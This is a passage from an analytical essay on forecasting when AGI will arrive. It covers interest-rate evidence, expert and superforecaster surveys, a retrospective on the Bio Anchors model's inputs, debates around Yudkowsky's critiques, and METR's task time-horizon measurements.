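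Actual rates were far below this. The real rate on American 30-year government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%, after being below zero as recently as March, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. They estimated that if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds alone. They called the evidence from interest rates the best outside-view evidence on AI timelines, but only one of several models a forecaster should use.

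The 31% assumes that investors are certain. If they give AI-driven growth a probability *p*, the rate on a bond lasting *T* years is, with *σ* at 1,

*r* = −(1/*T*) × ln[*p* × e^(−*T r*₁) + (1 − *p*) × e^(−*T r*₀)]

Here *r*₀ is the rate if everyone knows that growth will stay at 2%, and *r*₁ is the average rate over the bond's life if everyone knows when growth will jump to 30%.

| Probability of the jump | 10-year rate, if growth would jump in 5 years | 30-year rate, if growth would jump in 20 years |
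|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 17.0% | 12.3% |

Interest rates rise much less than proportionally with the probability of explosive growth, because savers value money most in the future where AI doesn't arrive and everyone is still comparatively poor. A 50% chance of explosive growth within five years would raise the ten-year rate to 7.7%, while the real rates that Chow and colleagues collected never exceeded 5%. They therefore had good grounds for saying that markets rejected the shortest timelines. But a 20% chance of the same growth in twenty years would add only 0.7 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, which moved by twice as much during 2022 for other reasons. Low rates are therefore much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of AGI by the 2040s.

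The evidence for the mechanism is respectable but limited. In America, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, but inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, and the periods compared overlap. The evidence on the effect of expecting to die comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

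Investors also find it harder to profit from mistakes in this market than in most others. An investor who thinks rates are too low can bet that they will rise, but the bet pays only once other investors agree, and it never pays if AI kills everyone first. An investor who is right about AGI might have to hold a losing position for years, so the market price deserves less trust than that of a share whose value the next earnings report will test.

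### Would AGI raise interest rates at all?

Later models by the economist Caleb Maresca differ even on the direction of the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that AI systems will take over paid work and that the richest households will control the most AI. Everyone then competes to get rich before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. But in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca finds that the safe interest rate can fall almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

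The second result is possible because households own different assets. If the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares, households that hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept a lower interest rate. Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains and thought them a minor problem. They argued that the rich have the most influence on asset prices and would want to save less, and that growth of 30% could not happen without most people benefiting. Maresca's model shows that this argument depends on who ends up holding which assets.

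In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measured how yields on US government bonds, the interest rates buyers earn, changed around major AI model releases. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

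On the simple theory behind the Ramsey rule, this would mean that investors reacted to good news about AI by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless wealth, which would be odd. Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations, including Maresca's, and say they can't distinguish among them with their data. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a newsletter essay, favours another of these explanations. Faster growth would make it easier for the American government to pay its debts, so investors who come to expect it may see the government's bonds as safer and accept a lower yield.

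Real rates have nevertheless risen. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. AI news does not appear to explain the rise, though someone who accepted the argument of 2023 might take it as a sign that investors were starting to expect AGI. The changes in the three days around each major AI release added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve none of it, so the paper calls the rise a puzzle.

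Others still think AI is responsible. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond markets may finally be responding to spending on AI. Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate of interest. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold prices down, which implies a lower rate.

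To infer from interest rates when well-informed people expect AGI, a forecaster has to know whether AGI would raise or lower rates. That depends on who would own the AI and whose wages would fall, so the method requires more knowledge about AI than it first seemed to. The 2023 argument from interest rates is still evidence against the idea that most investors then expected AGI within a few years, but it can't show whether their expectations were correct. Changes in yields since then don't show whether investors have changed their minds.

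### What the surveys ask

Surveys give dates more directly, but the dates depend heavily on what the question says.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, asked by AI Impacts in late 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
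| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters asked by the same institute | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
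| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes easier tests of conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |

The two dates from AI Impacts are 69 years apart, although the questions are nearly equivalent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. AI Impacts also told the researchers to assume, for both questions, that nothing seriously disrupts scientific progress. When people give such different answers to nearly the same question, neither answer can reflect a careful estimate of the date. The first date also changed quickly. It was 2060 when AI Impacts asked a year earlier.

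The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its members would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and thought it would become more likely than not only after that date.

The Metaculus dates are much earlier partly because the tasks are narrower. A system could complete them all and still be unable to do most office jobs, so the 2032 and 2050 forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Metaculus also attracts a different group of forecasters, volunteers with a strong interest in AI, who may know more about it than other forecasters or may be more inclined to expect rapid progress.

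These groups do use facts about AI, but the survey averages what their members know or assume and leaves out their reasons. A reader who adopts the result is therefore relying on judgements about AI that nobody has written down. That could still be wise if such groups have forecast AI well.

### How the 2022 tournament turned out

The best test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months in 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other subjects. The tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that helped others. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

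For one question, superforecasters and experts predicted the cost of computation for the largest AI training run. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median answer for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The superforecasters' medians were $100 million for 2030 and $300 million for 2050.

Stanford University's AI Index used Epoch AI's estimates of what the computation would have cost to rent, which were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google announced Gemini Ultra that December. By that measure, spending in 2023 had already passed both the superforecasters' figure for 2030 and the $100 million in Davidson's cautious case for 2036. Counting only electricity and the wear on chips the developer already owns gives lower estimates, but even then GPT-4 cost about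 $40 million. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, so the forecast for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed, though hardly anyone outside the company could have known.

The participants had reasons for expecting so little. Training costs had seemed stuck at around $10 million for several years. An earlier trend of rapid growth had broken, since GPT-3 cost under $5 million when the trend implied hundreds of millions. Technology companies were cutting budgets, and new research from DeepMind suggested that language models would soon run short of text. One team noted the view that the recent spending might just have been researchers showing off. The higher forecasts came partly from people who followed Cotra and asked what companies could afford and what a better model would be worth to them. On this question, reasoning about causes did better than extrapolating from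 the last few data points.

Another question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 5% chance of this happening by then.

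These misses matter for AGI timelines because a model can convert such answers into a date. Hadshar and the institute did this with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which resembles Cotra's model but uses how language models improve with scale, instead of biology, to estimate the computation required.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
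| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Probability by 2070 that participants gave when asked directly | not asked | 16% | 3.75% |

Spending growth was the biggest reason for the difference between the dates. In the last two rows, the superforecasters' own pessimistic inputs imply a 53% chance by 2070 under Epoch AI's model, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. These answers are consistent, because nobody had asked them to accept the model, and the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in one year, which AGI might not bring about. But the gap means that most of their scepticism did not come from their forecasts of spending and algorithms, so correcting those forecasts might not have changed their minds.

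### Do panels still beat individuals?

The defence of panels is that most people would have done worse. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several tests for AI. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that he had helped to create, of which the best system at the time solved 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so the panel's forecast was far too low, but Steinhardt's own would have been lower still.

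The arithmetic of averaging also supports panels, though less in a case like this. Suppose five people forecast a cost of $10 million, $20 million, $35 million, $60 million and $100 million. If the true figure is $40 million, the median forecast of $35 million is the closest. If it is $190 million, the median beats only the two lower forecasts. Across many unrelated questions, few people are on the right side of the median every time, so the median beats most of them. But when a panel errs in the same direction on every question about a subject, the people who are always at the end nearer the truth can beat the median repeatedly.

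Most errors in AI forecasts have been underestimates. In 2022 an outsider could hardly tell which members of a panel would be right, so the median was a sensible choice. A reader in 2026 can see that forecasters underestimated spending, the MATH scores and the Olympiad result, and has some reason to expect AI to improve faster than a panel predicts. This correction is based on past cases and has better data behind it than most outside views of AGI. But the data are about costs and test scores, and don't show how many years to take off a forecast of AGI. Forecasters can underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right that a system with excellent scores is a long way from doing everyone's job.

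## How have the forecasts and the objections fared since 2020?

Nobody can say yet who dated AGI best, because it hasn't arrived. Cotra's median date is still more than twenty years away, and an arrival in 2030 wouldn't prove her forecast wrong, because she gave that a chance of a little under 10%. But her model also includes forecasts of spending, computing prices and algorithmic progress, and six years is long enough to check those. Yudkowsky published no comparable set of numbers, but he made several claims about how AI would develop, and some of them can now be compared with what happened.

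### The inputs

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's version of the model, comparing its inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander used the report card in a retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, and applied most of it to Cotra's version as well. The table below uses his yearly rates. The forecast in the first row is his forecast for effective compute divided by his forecast for algorithmic progress.

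| | Forecast growth per year | Over five years | Measured growth per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 160 times | 3.6 times | 600 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 3.0 times | 240 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 600 times | 10.7 times | 140,000 times |

Because the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds, effective compute had grown about 230 times more after five years than the forecast implied. Growth that took five years would have taken a little over nine at the forecast pace. Crox's figures imply a larger error. He puts effective compute growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5 times a year, against a measured 12, and that difference compounds to a factor of about 2,500 over five years.

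Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on both spending and the price of computing, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's figure for that year was $1 billion, 2.5 times that estimate, while the superforecasters of 2022 expected $35 million for 2024. Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for companies training their models for longer, which explains some of the remaining gap in the first row.

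About three quarters of the error, counted in orders of magnitude, comes from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source, the study of image classifiers, implies growth of 1.7 times a year, or about 13 times in five years. She assumed slower progress, which made her estimate lower than the study's by a factor of between three and four, and the study's estimate was too low by a factor of about 18.

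Alexander attributes this to the classifiers all matching a result from 2012, which was by then an easy task with little left to gain. Researchers at the frontier have much more room to improve. He credits two early critics with noticing the weakness. Hobbhahn guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and nostalgebraist remarked, almost in passing, that readers should be wary of a forecast Cotra had spent so little time on. Yudkowsky also deserves some credit. His test in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* showed that Cotra's halving rate made the methods of 2006 look absurdly close to those of 2021, as one would expect if the rate was much too slow for new kinds of task.

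Alexander thinks correcting this one input would have brought her forecast very close to today's. That is true only if one also removes her ceiling on the total gain, which was a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. In the worked example for that anchor, algorithms that improve threefold a year reach the ceiling in a little over six years. After that, the date again depends on chips and budgets, so the correction moves it only from 2049 to 2044. Without the ceiling, the date moves to 2036, or to 2033 if the gains made between 2020 and 2025 also count. The ceilings themselves now look like a mistake. If the measured rate is correct, algorithms had improved by a factor of 240 by 2025, which is already more than the factor of 100 she allowed for the whole century in the short-horizon anchor.

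### How solid is the measured rate?

Epoch AI got its figure of threefold a year by comparing how efficiently text and vision models from different dates reach the same performance. It acknowledges that it had few data points, combined different tests, and couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

The figure may overstate lasting progress, because some improvements come from careful tuning that helps one family of models and doesn't carry over to the next. It may also be too low. The transformer beats older designs at today's scale but does worse at small scales, so a comparison that uses small models will miss much of what it contributed. (Mark Xu's account, in which extra computation helps an algorithm only within a certain range, would predict this.) According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies by a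 factor of ten depending on how hard the task is.

Crox used 1.5 times a year in his conservative scenario and thought that new training methods might have raised the rate to 10.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over five years | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8 times | 5.4 times |
| 3 times | 240 times | 10.8 times |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 36 times |

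The gains in the middle column differ by about four orders of magnitude, slightly more than the gap between the medians of the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. But even the slowest rate makes effective compute grow faster than the 3.6 times a year that Alexander attributes to Cotra. So on any of these estimates, the inputs grew faster than she forecast, though nobody can say precisely how much faster.

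### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox has put in Epoch AI's numbers, and that this "matches the current vibes". Crox started from settings that gave about 2040 for AI that can do every task in the economy. He changed two things, and only one of them was a measurement, so the match doesn't show that accurate measurements alone bring the old method to the answer most people in the field have reached by other routes.

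| What Crox changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 |
| Growth in computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Computation required | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

His summary gives an average date of 2030 across a range of assumptions, and 2035 in the conservative scenario. In the aggressive scenario, AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026, which looks wrong with less than three months to go.

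The third row needs the most scrutiny. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, and settled on 2.5%. He estimated those systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 methods. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take six more orders of magnitude. Starting from 2.5%, it would take a little over five, so automating all the tasks would require about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, down from the 10^36 the model had used before.

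The 2.5% and the six orders of magnitude are both judgements, as Crox says. Using 1% and eight orders instead gives a requirement of about 10^35. Yudkowsky says nobody knows this requirement, which is the computation that people with a given level of knowledge need for AGI. Better measurements of *C* have moved the date by about six years, and the rest of the move to 2030 comes from a new guess about *N*. The new guess has the advantage of starting from what existing systems can do, but it still isn't a measurement. Its agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm it, because the people who hold that opinion have been looking at the same systems.

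### Do the anchors still matter?

Cotra stated her requirements in FLOP using the methods of 2020. Two more years of threefold progress a year, from 2020 to 2022, raise Crox's 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP in that unit. The next table starts from this figure and shows when effective compute would pass each anchor's median if it kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. The last column assumes that spending on the largest run grows by a factor of 2.5 a year from $400 million in 2025.

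| Anchor | Date on Cotra's projections | Date at the measured rate | Cost of the largest run that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 | $400 million |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2027 | $2.5 billion |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 | $39 billion |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 | $98 billion |
| Long horizon | 2064 | 2034 | $1.5 trillion |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2037 | $24 trillion |

Nobody will spend $24 trillion on a training run, and Crox expected growth in computation to slow from about 2030 because of cost, so the last two dates are much too early. The upper rows are more informative. Effective compute seems to have already passed the median for the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, which is mild evidence against that anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5% weight. Because compute is growing so fast, the choice between a short and a medium horizon now changes the date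 by four years, compared with twelve on her projections.

Alexander also thinks the choice of anchor hardly mattered, but for a different reason. The high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium horizon leaves the forecast almost unchanged. He is right about the median. He also argues that the differences between horizons are negligible on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, which is less convincing because the short and long horizons are seven orders apart.

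He also says that METR's measurements have ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take an hour. This confuses two quantities with similar names. METR measures the length of task that a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon describes the system's training. A system trained on short horizons may still manage long tasks, as OpenAI's Dota player did, so we can't infer which of her horizons was right from the length of the tasks that AI can do today. Her short-horizon hypothesis will remain open until effective compute is well past 10^31 FLOP.

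Cruder calculations have arguably aged better than Cotra's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a later forecasting model, reports that in about 2000 both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the brain's operations per second to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so their dates are at the early end of the range and Cotra's is later than all of it. But they left out the computation needed for training, which Cotra included, and this made their dates earlier. If AGI does arrive around 2029, they will have been right partly because they ignored a real requirement.

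### Yudkowsky's predictions

Yudkowsky's most specific technical claim was that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo from the same period, he granted that the evidence somewhat supported Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction about scaling. But he wasn't persuaded that extending the design to 3 × 10^14 parameters and training it on 10^13 samples would produce something equal to a human. The parameter count is Cotra's own estimate for a transformative model.

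Nobody has tested the literal prediction, because no developer has trained a network of that size or kept GPT-3's design and training unchanged. But the prediction has done badly as a guess about where the approach would stop producing gains. Alexander judges that the scaling laws, which relate performance to computation and data, have mostly held. A sympathetic reader could count GPT-4 as "not far beyond" GPT-3 and attribute the later gains to new kinds of training. That reading would fit the prediction's wording, but the later systems still started from large language models, which Yudkowsky had not expected to get so far.

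He suggested mixture-of-experts as a possible route to cheaper AI, and many leading models now use a design of that name. But he imagined engineers training the component networks separately, whereas today's developers usually train them together inside one network. He qualified the suggestion with "perhaps", so it counts only slightly for or against him.

More broadly, Yudkowsky expected somebody to find a different way of using computation that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds no such shift by early 2026. He sees two breaks in the trends. The first came in about 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and Cotra knew about it. The second came in about 2024, when reasoning models appeared and the length of the tasks that AI could complete began to rise more steeply. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program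 can check, and the models learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. They therefore use much more computation when running than earlier models did.

Alexander doesn't think this is as big an insight as the one Yudkowsky was predicting, and there are good reasons for his view. Reasoning models are still deep networks trained by gradient descent, and they begin as ordinary language models. Reinforcement learning was not new either, since AlphaStar used it and Cotra built examples around AlphaStar. Crox could also fit the change into the old framework by allowing that algorithmic progress might have sped up.

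Still, reasoning models made a difference. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) says that capabilities were accelerating on leading benchmarks, "propped up by the establishment of reasoning models". Cotra's *R* counts only the computation used in training, so her model doesn't directly represent improvements from using more computation on each question. Alexander cites this omission as one reason to doubt that reasoning models explain her error. They probably don't explain much of an error in inputs. But Yudkowsky did warn about progress from sources the forecaster wasn't measuring. Reasoning models are best counted as a partial success for him. Developers found a new way to use computation, but it added to the returns from scaling rather than replacing scaling.

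Yudkowsky's remaining claim was that 2050 was too late. He argued that if the methods of 2020 would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander takes this to mean that AGI comes early either because deep learning works quickly or because something replaces it, and he thinks the first has happened. Yudkowsky therefore looks right that 2050 was too late, but for the reason he had thought less likely. Kokotajlo predicted both the earlier arrival and the reason for it, since he expected existing methods to work with far less computation than Cotra's median.

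Alexander's verdict that Cotra's conclusion was twenty years too late compares her date with what people now expect, so even the direction of her error is provisional. He says that only those who think current methods will fail still give remote dates. But the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked in spring 2026, still gave a median of 2050 on a demanding definition. If AGI takes until the 2040s, Alexander's verdict will need correcting.

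### The bet and the kindergarten

Yudkowsky has twice come close to giving a date. In 2017 he made a half-serious bet with Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that he didn't expect AGI from scaling ChatGPT alone and that it would take "*surprisingly* long from here". He added that a child conceived that day might have a fair chance of reaching kindergarten.

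A child conceived then would start kindergarten in about September 2028, so he seems to have considered about six years "surprisingly long". On a generous reading, his median for human extinction was late 2028, but a "fair chance" needn't mean 50%, and he had avoided naming a median. The remark will be easy to judge in two years. His statement that scaling ChatGPT wouldn't be enough has held up so far, since AGI hasn't arrived and developers have done more than scale.

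### The argument of December 2025

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky asked others to check his account of the history. He said that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, particularly its Oxford members, had held bad beliefs about timelines and the chance of catastrophe, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. His example for timelines was Cotra's median. He wanted evidence that people who expected AGI sooner had held real power over money before ChatGPT appeared. He excluded later opinions because he thought ChatGPT had removed the social penalty for expecting AGI soon. In the discussion, he described his 2021 essay as "clearly correct in retrospect".

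The philosopher Toby Ord answered the charge about Oxford with data. In 2017 he had asked well-known staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, seventeen years after he asked, and removing any single answer doesn't change it. Ord, whose own median was 2034, thought the dates had held up well.

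His poll is good evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong about what people at Oxford believed, at least in this group. It doesn't show who controlled the money, which Yudkowsky had called the crux. One reply said that many Open Philanthropy staff had median estimates of less than thirty years until AGI, and that most of its safety funding seemed to be aimed at cases where AGI came sooner and the danger was greater. An engineer on Davidson's 2023 report said that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly finished before ChatGPT came out, so the foundation was working on earlier dates before public opinion changed. These are insiders' recollections, and nobody in the exchange produced a breakdown of grants. Yudkowsky replied that funders who think AGI is probably far off, and pay for some work just in case, tend to get papers that do more harm than good.

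Several people disputed that Cotra's date had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. One commenter guessed that her median of 2050 for transformative AI would correspond to about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone, and compared that with Yudkowsky's implied date of 2028. Cotra's date will prove closer unless such an AI arrives before 2042, the midpoint. The commenter also said that Cotra would deserve credit for resisting prominent forecasts of AGI by 2027 if those proved too early.

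Yudkowsky answered that he had never offered a rival forecast. He had said that nobody knew, that Cotra's premises were false and, when pressed for a direction, that her dates were too late. The commenter thought this too convenient for someone who had made the bet and the kindergarten remark, and who pushed back mainly against late dates. Yudkowsky said that he disliked the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, and had long been telling people to stop trading timelines. He can fairly criticise a method without having a better one, but someone who declines to give probabilities can't claim a better record on dates, because there is nothing to score. The case that his essay was vindicated has to rest on its argument about what such calculations can show, and on the direction of the error.

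Another participant denied that Cotra's date had failed. Her definition of transformative AI requires the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year if people use the technology wherever it is profitable, and this participant's median for that was still about 2045. The reply is a sound defense of the forecast as Cotra defined it, since AI could do nearly all office work well before it raised growth tenfold, and factories, power stations and laws could hold growth down for years. But it doesn't defend the forecast as a date for AGI, which is how many readers used it. Cotra had also lowered her threshold in 2022 to systems that automate AI research, which makes the date earlier.

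### The worst method except for the others

One defender claimed only that Bio Anchors was a bad way to forecast timelines but better than every other way, and agreed that the argument was somewhat crazy in absolute terms. When asked whether investing a lot in it would then be a mistake, the defender answered "maybe" and asked what the alternative was.

The part that worried this defender most was an assumption behind the comparison between networks and brains. It says that at any given time, human designs fall short of nature's by roughly the same factor in different fields, so that one can estimate the shortfall from other machines and apply it to AI. The support for this was an eight-page document. The defender listed what would make it more believable:

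- a stated rule for choosing what to measure, and a reason for comparing the size of a brain with the size of a network when one could compare the computation used to train each
- more pairs of natural and artificial objects
- the same comparison for machines of 1950 or 2000, to see whether the factor was equally steady then
- a theory that predicts a steady factor, perhaps because evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, so that the amount of searching each has done matters more than how it searches

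This concession is more useful than the slogan because it turns Yudkowsky's complaint about the 20 watts into a question that evidence could answer either way. If the factor varied widely from one machine to the next, that would show he was right to distrust the comparison. The defender thought the work would take a great deal of effort, and that the people doing it would spend their time better on Davidson's model.

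Kokotajlo offered a different defence. He recalled replacing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimates and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky said the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, and asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part.

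A commenter on Alexander's retrospective raised a similar suspicion, suggesting that social pressure had fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance and that if she had used a faster rate for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander answered that she had little room to adjust the algorithmic rate, because only one suitable study existed. The commenter replied that her 2022 revision had brought the date forward through about five changes, none of which simply raised that rate. Both are right about the spreadsheet, which left little room to adjust the algorithmic rate but more room elsewhere. Measurements since 2020 have further limited the choice of rate, because anyone who now enters 1.3 for algorithmic progress has to explain away the evidence for a higher figure. They haven't limited the choice of training requirement, on which Kokotajlo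 and Cotra disagreed.

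## Does forecasting from measured AI abilities escape the objection?

A forecaster who measures what AI systems can do doesn't have to guess how much computation an ability requires. METR, the research group behind the graph of task lengths, takes this approach. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

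Forecasting from measured abilities removes one of the difficulties Yudkowsky found in Bio Anchors. Better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms all lengthen the tasks that AI can complete, so the forecaster can follow one trend without working out what each contributes. If researchers find a new way of using computation, the measurements will reflect it as soon as METR tests the resulting model.

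### Timing the tasks on people

METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates instead. Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

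chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
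|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% reliability is about a tenth of its horizon at 50%. If the same curve held for very short tasks, its horizon at 99% would be about 19 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

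A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for the tests to measure reliably. In March, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and has more often had to guess how long they take people.

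METR published a new version in November 2026 that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evidence that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

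### From sixteen hours to a working year

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every *T* months, it reaches *L* hours after

*T* × log₂(*L*/16) months

Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.4 more doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.0. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, entered in the table as 207 days. The 89-day estimate comes from METR's data since 2024, and the four-month estimate comes from Newsroom America.

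| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (spring 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 207 days | 23 months (February 2028) | 47 months (February 2030) |

The starting point is uncertain too. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That is three and a half doublings, or 14 months if each doubling takes four months. The required reliability matters about as much. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon instead delays the forecast date for a horizon of one working month by 13 months at the same rate.

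The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and updated its testing software. METR (2026) reports that its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over seven doublings, that moves the forecast date about eight months earlier, even though no model improved.

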